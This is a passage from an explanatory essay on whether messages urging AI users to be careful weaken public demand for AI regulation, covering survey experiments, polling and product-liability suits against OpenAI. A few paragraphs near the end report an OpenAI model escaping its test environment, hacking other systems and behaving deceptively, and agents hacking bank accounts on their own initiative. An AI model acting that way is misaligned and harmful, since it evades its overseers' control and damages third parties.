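The advice about similarity is harder to reconcile with the experiments. Raimi cites evidence that people who do one green thing are more willing to do another if the two are alike, but most of that research compares behaviours with each other, not with policies. In the carbon-tax experiments, only the nudge that addressed the same problem as the tax reduced support for it. Similarity may lead people to see two measures either as parts of one effort or as substitutes. If so, similarity is safe only when people are also told that the behaviour is not enough.

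To support the guideline on larger goals, Raimi cites studies in which environmental appeals increased support for environmental policy, while appeals to save money reduced it or left it unchanged. This is a problem for most advice about chatbots, which also appeals to self-interest.

As an illustration, a school that followed all four guidelines might tell pupils: "Check every quotation against its source. This protects your essay, but it won't make the chatbot invent fewer quotations. Better testing by its developer could do that, and we all deserve reliable information." An AI company would have little reason to include the sentence about developer testing.

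Messages that combine personal and political action seem to be popular. *Americans and policymakers underestimate endorsement for the most popular climate solution narrative* (2025) describes surveys of 1,500 members of the American public and 500 local policymakers. Many people endorsed messages calling for both changes in behaviour and new policies, but both groups greatly underestimated how many. A politician who makes this mistake may think a law is riskier than it is. People who endorsed such messages more strongly also supported climate policy more, though they may have liked the messages because they already liked the policies. A further experiment with 2,060 people found tentative evidence that reading some climate messages increases policy support.

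A much larger experiment, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 Americans to see how to get people to act politically. An advisory group chose them from about 60 proposals, according to *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (The Stanford Daily, 2026). Participants could then sign up for newsletters, write to their representatives or donate money, so some outcomes were closer to policy demand than survey ratings are.

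The most consistently effective message told people that collective action had worked before, could work again and would make them feel good and connected to others. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. A message about guilt and historical responsibility had no significant effect on any outcome. If the groups were equal, roughly 1,700 people saw each message, so the experiment could have missed an effect of two or three points but probably not a ten-point effect.

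The guilt message was about the collective responsibility of rich countries, not personal habits, so its result doesn't show that blaming individuals fails. The megastudy shows which messages encourage advocacy, but not whether adding a request for personal action would weaken them. Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) recommends pairing lessons about lifestyle with support for collective action, and the megastudy's most effective message would be an obvious one to try in that pairing.

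Confidence in government may matter too. Stanford University's *What actually motivates people to take climate action* describes research in which the strongest predictor of people's climate engagement, including changes to their own lifestyles, was their belief that government could handle complex environmental problems. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a message should explain what a law could achieve as well as the limits of personal action.

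### What the appeal gains in the first place

An appeal that hardly changes behaviour isn't worth even a small loss of policy support. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes, Hardaker and colleagues estimated that the average effect of unpaid, voluntary measures on green behaviour was zero. The data were about 64 times as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not.

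The size of that correction depends on the method. The correction relied almost entirely on a model that treats larger effects in smaller studies as a sign of bias. When the researchers used only models of how journals select results, the estimate was 0.06 standard deviations, and the data did not clearly favour either an effect or no effect.

The correction reduced the average effect of appeals from 0.27 standard deviations to 0.02. For nudges, the average fell from 0.35 to 0.17, and the data slightly favoured a real effect. The comparison is rough because there were only about ten estimates of each, but it suggests that changing how a choice is presented has more effect than asking people to behave well.

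The same may not be true of AI. Checking a chatbot's answer benefits the person who checks, usually within minutes, whereas turning off a light does almost nothing noticeable for the climate, so users have a better reason to follow advice to check. An experiment on a chatbot notice should separately measure whether users follow the advice and whether it affects their politics.

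## What has been measured about AI messages and demand for regulation?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a message asking them to manage AI's risks themselves, then measured their support for a law. The two closest projects seem to have published only their designs. *Translating AI literacy into public participation in AI policy*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults on whether AI literacy leads people to take part in AI policy, partly by changing how capable and responsible they feel. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that measures both support for AI regulation and whether participants opt in to improving their own skills, but it tests the effect of economic literacy, not of an appeal to responsibility.

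Researchers have tested many other messages about AI. The results show roughly how much a short text can change opinion on regulation, and how rarely that change leads people to act.

### Messages about energy and jobs

People who scold chatbot users often quote figures on AI's energy use. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how such figures affect readers who aren't asked to cut back. They gave 2,142 Americans either no text or one of four short ones. Two texts warned that AI could use as much electricity as some countries, and that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The other two described how AI could save energy in buildings. The researchers attributed each message to either a scientist or a journalist, but the choice of source made little difference.

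Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies, on a scale from −100 to 100. People who had read nothing averaged about 42. The warning raised support by 5.4 points, and the optimistic text lowered it by 4.2, though the fall was not statistically significant. The evidence for the rise is weaker than its p-value of 0.027 suggests, because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. That choice was legitimate because they had registered the prediction in advance, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.054.

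The warning also lowered people's expected use of chatbots over the next six months, by 9.3 points on a similar scale. The same text therefore made people plan to use AI less and probably made them want more regulation, which is mild evidence that both can come from the same worry. It doesn't show how planning to cut back affects support for regulation, which might have risen further if nobody had planned to do so. Adding "so please send fewer prompts" to half of the warnings would have directly tested the effect of appealing for personal restraint.

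Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a much larger experiment on AI, automation and jobs, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In late 2024, participants read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or none. The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. A third said both outcomes were possible and made both promises. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the statements.

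Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those figures.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. As evidence about demand for regulation, that conclusion needs a qualification, because one of the petitions supported promoting AI. Nearly all of the fall in mobilisation after the balanced statement came from people who would otherwise have signed that petition. Only the optimistic statement clearly reduced willingness to sign the petition for protecting workers, by 2.3 points.

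The pessimistic statement made people noticeably more supportive of intervention but no more willing to sign a petition. One possible reason is that the politician had just promised to deal with the problem, so a petition may have seemed unnecessary. That would be a form of perceived sufficiency, based on a politician's promise rather than users' caution. Battiston and colleagues did not test this explanation, and people may just find it easier to say they support intervention than to sign their name.

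About 43% of all participants said they would sign the petition, but only around 3% signed on its website, and the researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer made any detectable difference to policy preferences. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, which may have outweighed the effect of a few paragraphs attributed to an invented politician.

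### Blaming users or blaming systems

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that designs messages for campaigners, has come closer to the question of personal responsibility. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a common pattern of thinking it calls "bad actors, not rigged systems". People with this view think of AI as an objective tool. When it causes harm, they blame whoever was using it and see less need for government to regulate the industry.

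If that pattern is widespread, a message about careful use would reinforce something people already believe. The FrameWorks Institute's research involved 8,255 people, including 7,867 in survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. According to the institute's methods supplement, one message said society has a collective responsibility to make sure AI is beneficial, another assigned that responsibility to government, and none assigned it to individuals. The researchers also asked about policies, such as letting people sue companies whose AI products cause harm, but their published survey results concern people's understanding of AI.

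Some participants read that AI "echoes" society's biases, and others read that it echoes the interests of powerful people. Compared with a group that read nothing, the version about power raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5%, and the version about bias alone raised it by 1.75%. A systemic explanation seems to help people see a harm, but these figures don't measure whether they then want a law.

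The institute's evidence on remedies comes from interviews. People who read about the power behind AI were more inclined to suggest systemic solutions, such as data transparency and better regulation of the industry. People who read that AI "amplifies" biases suggested more government regulation, but also training for programmers and media literacy for ordinary users. They apparently found it easy to think of individual and institutional remedies in the same conversation. This counts against a strong version of Chater and Loewenstein's claim that seeing a problem in one frame makes it hard to see it in the other. However, an interviewer's repeated questions give people more chances to switch frames than daily life does.

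Blaming users may also be less common for chatbot errors than for AI in general. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Fifteen percent agreed that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, while 49% disagreed. Two-thirds knew that AI may answer a factual question wrongly. A notice to check important information would tell these people little they didn't already know, and they could follow it without concluding that errors are the user's fault.

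Jobs may be different. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that focus group participants cared deeply about AI's effect on employment but rarely connected it to political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This is probably the closest anyone has come to observing the suspected pattern in AI. But the study recorded what people said and didn't test the effect of a message, and many Americans would have felt responsible for their careers before anyone told them to learn to use AI.

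Trippenbach and colleagues also had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages, four at a time, to find which would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction ranked lowest. Feeling responsible for one's own job evidently doesn't stop a message about jobs from being relatively persuasive. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so even the top message might persuade very few people to act.

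Some researchers think that personal competence increases support for regulation. In *When citizens support AI policies*, Liu, Makady and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,252 people and found an indirect link between following AI news and supporting AI policy, through discussing the news and becoming more AI-literate. The strength of the link depended on "AI efficacy", roughly people's confidence that they can handle AI. The University of Florida's *Empowering Citizens in the Age of AI* recommends building that confidence to encourage informed engagement with policy. The survey data are correlational, and people who already care about AI policy may read more about AI. Still, the finding is the opposite of what one would expect if capable users generally concluded that they needed no help from government.

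Competence may not be enough, either. The research institute Data & Society reports in *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* that audiences at the New York Public Library wanted practical ways to take collective action, which it says current AI literacy doesn't offer. People who attend a library event about AI are hardly typical, but their interest suggests that literacy courses could add a simple lesson on how to comment on a bill.

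### Competing worries and competing remedies

Critics say that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, or no headlines.

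The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harms. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result close to the threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such reduction.

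A forum post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, generalizes from this that people should assume claims about one AI worry distracting from another are false. That seems reasonable as a starting assumption about worries. It also weakens the argument by Maitra and colleagues that limited attention forces stories about users and stories about policy to compete, at least for individual readers' attention, though editors still have to choose which stories to put on the front page.

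But a personal-responsibility message offers a remedy as well as a warning, and one remedy can reduce support for another even when concern about one risk doesn't reduce concern about another. Someone who buys a good lock, for example, may see less need for a police patrol. In the carbon-tax experiments, the green-energy nudge reduced support for the tax, which addresses the same problem, while the pension nudge did not. Hoes and Gilardi's result is therefore reassuring about warnings, but provides little evidence about notices that tell users what to do.

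### Who the public wants to manage AI

Large majorities in surveys want more regulation of AI. *UK Compass* reports a British survey from December 2025 (effective sample 2,774) in which 85% said the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. It also cites surveys by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes in which support for AI regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25.

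Chatbots and their notices about mistakes spread rapidly during those years. If the notices seriously reduced support for regulation, something else increased it by more. The trend doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because support might have risen faster without the notices.

The public is much less confident that governments can regulate AI. In the British survey, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. According to The Next Web (2026), 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. Pew also found that confidence in government regulation of AI is now lower among Democrats than among Republicans (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026).

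The British figures suggest that distrust doesn't usually make people give up on laws, since most people who want laws must also doubt that government can control AI. Distrust could still lead people to rely on themselves, as it led Gary Marcus to propose a boycott.

These questions, however, are about governments and companies, and don't offer "people who use AI" as an answer. A respondent who thinks parents should be mainly responsible for children's chatbot use, but also prefers laws to voluntary guidelines, would count only as a supporter of stronger laws. To learn how many people see AI's risks as mainly an individual matter, pollsters would have to ask them that, preferably about one harm at a time.

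Support for regulation is so high that a fall of a few points would still leave a comfortable majority, but demand for it is weaker. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in five countries in which people ranked AI as a problem below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Large majorities supported bottle deposits in the 1970s, and Congress still didn't pass a national law. A message that left survey answers unchanged but made people slightly less likely to contact a legislator could matter more than one that lowered support from 85% to 80%.

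### How far the climate findings carry over

Sparkman and colleagues' checklist significantly reduced support only for a tax on individuals. Most of the AI laws under discussion would instead put the cost on companies, which should protect support for them. Support for rules that inconvenience users, such as age checks that require adults to show identification, is more at risk.

AI is also less partisan than climate change, at least in the United States. In Eom and colleagues' survey, about 85% each of Republicans, Democrats and independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. People may be easier to persuade on an issue where they have no party line to follow, so a message about AI could have a larger effect than one about carbon. The effect may also fade sooner, as it did in Battiston and colleagues' follow-up.

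The comparison with climate policy depends most on which AI risk the message is about. Individuals can do something useful about chatbot errors, over-reliance and children's use. In one respect, this makes it more plausible than in climate policy that people will think personal action is enough. A student who checks a quotation ends up with the right quotation. She may correctly conclude that she has dealt with her own problem, then start to think that the wider problem is under control.

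But many people don't think AI is a problem for them. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 49% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% considered it that risky for themselves. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a similar reaction in small focus groups. The research firm Engagious ran the groups in July and August to design messages in favour of AI safeguards, and recorded participants' moment-by-moment reactions. The argument that AI is making people dumber was poorly received because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though they worried about children. Someone who thinks other people are at risk can't easily conclude that her own caution has removed the danger, and she may want rules that protect them.

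News about children provides similar evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when stories about suicides linked to chatbots became prominent. Some people evidently responded to those stories by looking up regulation, though parents could have responded only by supervising their children more closely. A search is much weaker evidence of demand for regulation than a letter to Congress.

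Catastrophic risks are different because no habit of ordinary users looks like a solution to them. The same is true when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, act against their makers' intentions. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In an incident that Engagious used in its second round of focus groups, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Double-checking a chatbot's answers would not have protected the people it hacked.

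Users have some influence over agents they run themselves. They can refuse to give an agent access to their bank accounts, for instance, and a company could present that as their responsibility. But people may not accept this argument if the agent chose the harmful method. In an experiment described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed an AI that hacked bank accounts on its own initiative much more than the user who had asked it to make money.

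Voluntary promises by companies are more likely than appeals to personal responsibility to weaken support for regulating catastrophic AI risk. In the climate research, a painless policy reduced support more than an appeal to virtue did. A company's pledge to test its own models offers a similar way to avoid a difficult law. The British public prefers laws to voluntary guidelines, which suggests that a vague pledge wouldn't satisfy many people, but the survey didn't show respondents a detailed and credible one.

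Engagious's participants supported six specific safety measures, including a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not convince conservatives that catastrophic risks were plausible. The second round replaced those warnings with the story of the escaped model, which Engagious says had "a sizable persuasive effect". The groups had no control condition, and both the participants and other parts of the script may have differed between rounds, so the comparison gives campaigners a useful hint but does not measure the story's effect.

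### Could small precautions change how people see large risks?

An appeal about everyday errors might still affect opinion on catastrophic risk by changing what people think AI is. FrameWorks Institute found that describing AI as a computer program without awareness or consciousness calmed people who had feared it would take over, and they began to talk about it as a technology that humans control. A notice telling users to check a chatbot's answers similarly presents AI as a fallible tool and the user as the person in charge. Someone who sees that notice every day might find a warning about uncontrollable AI harder to believe.

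There is better evidence for an effect in the other direction. Brodeur and colleagues' warning about electricity also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic, on a 200-point scale, about AI's impact on humanity in general, although the text mentioned only energy and emissions. The optimistic text had no significant effect on that question. A notice might therefore increase concern about larger risks if people take it as a warning, but might do very little if they take it as reassurance.

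Which of these happens could depend on the wording. A message like "This system invents facts, and its makers can't yet prevent it" warns about the technology, whereas "Remember to double-check" is mostly about what the user should do. I would expect only the second to make AI seem under control, but nobody appears to have compared them.

### An experiment that would test the claim

Researchers could answer the main question with an ordinary survey experiment. The experiment would need five groups, because comparing a personal message with only a policy message would repeat the weakness of *Costly Distractions*.

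| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| No message | A short text about something other than AI |
| Personal | "Chatbots sometimes invent facts. Check important answers before relying on them." |
| Institutional | "Chatbots sometimes invent facts. The law should require outside tests before release." |
| Both | The fact about chatbots, followed by both requests |
| Personal, with its limits | The personal message, then: "Checking protects you. It doesn't make the chatbot safer for anyone else." |

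The researchers should register the three most important comparisons in advance: the personal message against no message, the personal and institutional messages together against the institutional message alone, and the two personal messages against each other. The last comparison would show whether honesty in the personal message protects support for institutional action, as it seemed to do with the green-energy nudge.

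Participants would answer an open question about what should be done before the survey mentioned any law. They would then rate two laws, one requiring accuracy tests for chatbots and one requiring companies to test agents for dangerous behaviour. None of the messages mentions agents, so if the personal message also lowered support for the agent law, that would be evidence that appeals about small risks affect opinion on large ones. Participants should also say how much of the problem they think careful users can solve, so that researchers can check whether this belief explains any fall in support.

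By the formula given earlier, a study would need about 1,370 people per group, or 6,850 in total, to detect a five-point fall in support. Battiston and colleagues recruited more people than that.

Measuring real action is harder. Participants could choose to send their representative a message supporting the accuracy law, a message opposing it, or nothing. If only 3% sent a supportive message, the same share that signed Battiston and colleagues' petitions, a study of this size could reliably detect an effect only if the personal-responsibility message cut that share by about half. The survey should make sending easy by providing a prepared message that participants can edit and send without leaving the page. If 20% sent a supportive message, the same study could detect a drop of about four percentage points.

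The researchers should survey everyone again several weeks later. If only half of the participants returned, each group would have about 685 people, and the researchers could reliably detect only falls of about seven points or more. To detect a five-point fall in the second survey, they would need to start with twice as many people. They could also send half of each group its message again every few days until the second survey, which would better match the experience of someone who sees the same notice whenever she opens a chatbot.

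## Does placing responsibility on users protect AI companies?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He had started by asking it for help with homework, then began to confide in it. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and validated his plans.

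OpenAI's lawyers replied in November, attributing the harm at least in part to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted by Futurism). According to Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide*, they cited terms of use under which minors need a parent's consent, nobody may use ChatGPT for self-harm, and users should not treat it as a "sole source of truth". They also said that the chatbot had given Adam suicide hotline information more than 100 times and that he had found ways around its warnings. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company's answer had to include "difficult facts" about his mental health.

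The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*).

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with about a dozen similar ones. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that the judge had paused them until a trial judge took over. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that the group behind many of the suits filed four more in October and expected them to join the others. No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence yet.

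### How a misuse defence works

Americans who sue over a dangerous product usually argue that its design was defective, that the maker failed to warn of a risk, or both. With software, they may first have to show that it counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design. Character.AI later agreed to settle, so that case won't produce a ruling on misuse.

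Misuse defeats a claim completely only in narrow circumstances. Under California's standard jury instructions, the company has to prove that the use was too extraordinary to reasonably foresee. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on its chairs.

OpenAI's terms may make it hard to prove that the harm was unforeseeable. A company that forbids people from using its chatbot for self-harm has evidently thought of the possibility. The parents can make the same point about the monitoring system and the hotline messages. OpenAI could answer that it foresaw the danger and took reasonable precautions, but the dispute would then be about whether those precautions were good enough, which is what the parents want to argue about.

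Misuse that a company should have foreseen can still reduce what it pays. California juries divide fault by percentage, so if a jury put a family's losses at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the person who died, the family could recover at most $7 million. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that some other states follow "contributory negligence", under which a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing, and that others deny compensation once the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%. Jurors would judge a teenager by the care they expect of someone that age. The family also has to prove causation, and American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party liable for another person's suicide.

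A warning is less likely to protect a company that could have made the product safer instead. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law, says that a company should generally remove a risk through design where it reasonably can, rather than just warn about it. A warning offers more protection when nobody knows how to remove the risk. OpenAI might argue that this is true of factual errors, which no developer has eliminated. That argument would be harder to make about a chatbot that continues a conversation after its monitoring system has flagged danger.

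A warning also has to describe the risk that caused the harm. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes and the clause about a "sole source of truth" both tell users to check facts, but neither warns that a lonely teenager might become dependent on the chatbot. The *Restatement* says that clauses making customers use a service at their own risk don't bar product liability claims for physical injury.

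Warnings have already helped OpenAI in a different kind of case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The court also ruled for OpenAI because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and the radio host couldn't show any damage. A warning about errors matters more in a defamation case than in a case about a death, because defamation depends on what a reader takes to be true.

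A Canadian tribunal, however, rejected a similar argument from Air Canada in 2024. The chatbot on the airline's website had given a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares, and the airline argued that he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and ordered the airline to compensate him. It also rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

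### Whom people blame when AI causes harm

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls what critics fear a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. The human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on pilots who had to take over suddenly from an autopilot.

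This protection can be partial. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had already settled with members of the victim's family, and it suspended its tests.

People can also blame the AI itself. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested whether wording encourages this. In the study, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version made the AI the subject of active sentences ("Dr. A.I. made an error"), while the other presented it as a tool built by a company. Students rated how responsible each party was on a scale from 1 to 100.

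On average, the students rated the company's responsibility at 71, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at 42. These add up to 162, so the students weren't dividing a fixed amount of responsibility. Petersen and Almor conclude that presenting the AI as an agent lowered the company's responsibility, but the evidence is weak. The company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording (72 against 69), and the reduction appeared only in a statistical model that accounted for students' experience with AI (p = 0.036).

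Another of the bank-hacking experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* is more relevant to the misuse defence because it included the AI's developer. In one version, the AI again chose the crime by itself, and the developer had skipped the security tests. In the other, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI knowing from its tests that the AI could do this. Participants blamed the malicious user more than the innocent one but rated the developer about the same in both versions, so a guilty user apparently didn't excuse the company. However, the developer had arguably behaved worse in the version with the malicious user, which could have raised its ratings enough to hide a reduction due to the user's guilt.

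Mentioning the developer at all also lowered people's ratings of the user, compared with an earlier experiment that left the developer out, but barely changed their ratings of the AI. This suggests that telling the public what a company did before release might reduce the blame on users.

Blaming an AI could even help hold its maker to account. Killoran and Park (2026) argue in an opinion article, *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, that such blame contains clues about what went wrong. A patient who complains that "I couldn't change what it decided" may be pointing to a hospital that gave its staff too little power to overrule the software. They accept the danger that institutions will hide behind "the algorithm made the decision". Their main example is a lawsuit accusing the insurer UnitedHealth of using a faulty algorithm to deny care. But UnitedHealth, rather than blaming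 the algorithm, says in its defence that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

### Juries have to divide the blame

People answering a survey can rate the user, the AI and the company as all highly responsible. When a jury divides fault by percentage, the shares have to add up to 100, so a larger share for the user leaves less for everyone else. The misuse defence may therefore work better in court than in public opinion.

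Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as mock jurors, each judging two cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. Three participants gave the same initial figures in a case about a leaked manuscript, but their second answers differed widely. The last two columns apply their answers to a $100,000 loss, under rules that deduct the victim's share and make each defendant pay only its own.

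| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim is owed | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | | |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Juror A assigned all of the AI's fault to the company. Juror B increased everyone's share proportionally, and Juror C moved fault from both the AI and the company to the two individuals. If the user had no money, the victim would collect $55,000 under Juror A's figures and $30,000 under Juror C's.

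About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case, for a total of 97 decisions. In 71 of those decisions, participants shifted fault to the victim, the user or both once the AI was excluded. By a stricter measure that does not count proportional scaling like Juror B's, this happened in 26 of 95. Some of these shifts may have been reasonable, because the researchers wrote two of the four cases so that the company did not contribute to the harm. Participants also did not hear lawyers argue or discuss the cases with other jurors.

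Real juries may treat companies more harshly. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals. But the same jurors were also suspicious of injured people, the attitude a misuse defence relies on. To limit the harm to victims, Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting them collect full compensation from any party that carelessly deployed or used generative AI. That party would then have to recover the other responsible parties' shares from them.

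### When users should be responsible

Some harms are the user's fault. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, then kept defending the citations after the court questioned them. Looking up a case takes a lawyer a few minutes, and clients pay lawyers partly to do it. If the company that made the chatbot had to pay instead, lawyers would have less reason to check.

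Deliberate misuse is another clear case. When participants in the bank-hacking experiments read about a user who ordered the crime, and heard nothing about a developer, they gave the user 87 out of 100 for blame and the AI 47. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports a related argument in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The woman suing says ChatGPT encouraged the attack, and OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. A court could accept that argument and still reject the misuse defence in the Raine case, where the parents say OpenAI's system kept flagging the danger.

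The hardest cases involve adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of five people whose families brought wrongful death claims as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Most adults can decide for themselves whether to discuss painful subjects with a chatbot, and a company afraid of lawsuits might end conversations that comfort them. But according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs in these cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. If it did, a user's choice to continue is weaker evidence of what he would have wanted with a clear head.

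### Where legislators have put the duty

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would keep doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals responsible for the advice they give with the help of AI. Developers that published technical information about their models would be protected from civil suits over errors in such work, unless they had acted recklessly. American law already does something similar for medicines. A drug maker can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient.

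The comparison also shows a weakness in the bill, since a drug maker is still liable for a badly made drug. A doctor can catch an odd recommendation for one patient, but she may never notice that the same tool makes the same mistake in a thousand clinics. The developer can find and fix such errors much more easily, and immunity would give it less reason to try. The bill also would not protect OpenAI from the Raines' lawsuit, because Adam was not a professional advising clients.

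Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to make sure their staff understand AI well enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such measures. Even the original requirement is about how well people handle AI, but it makes employers responsible for training them instead of leaving it entirely to workers.

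The EU is also making it easier to sue over defective software. Its new product liability rules, which cover AI, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A court can still reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but a company can't use its terms of service to exclude its liability to them.

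The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft, would put more responsibility on developers by making them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. If an AI agent hacked a hospital while doing an innocent task for someone else, the hospital could sue the developer. The clause doesn't seem to cover harm to the user, so a family like the Raines would probably still depend on ordinary product liability law. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

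These measures don't divide neatly into those that favour companies and those that favour users. The RISE Act would reward developers for disclosure, and the SAFE AI Act would leave open who pays when a user comes to harm. In both cases, legislators are deciding who is best placed to prevent a particular kind of harm, and telling everyone to use AI responsibly doesn't help them decide.

### The lawsuits and investigations came anyway

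Telling users to be careful hasn't kept regulators and courts away. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had already sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight attorneys general mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of falsely calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". The complaints cover dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, the collection of children's data and agents that commit computer crimes.

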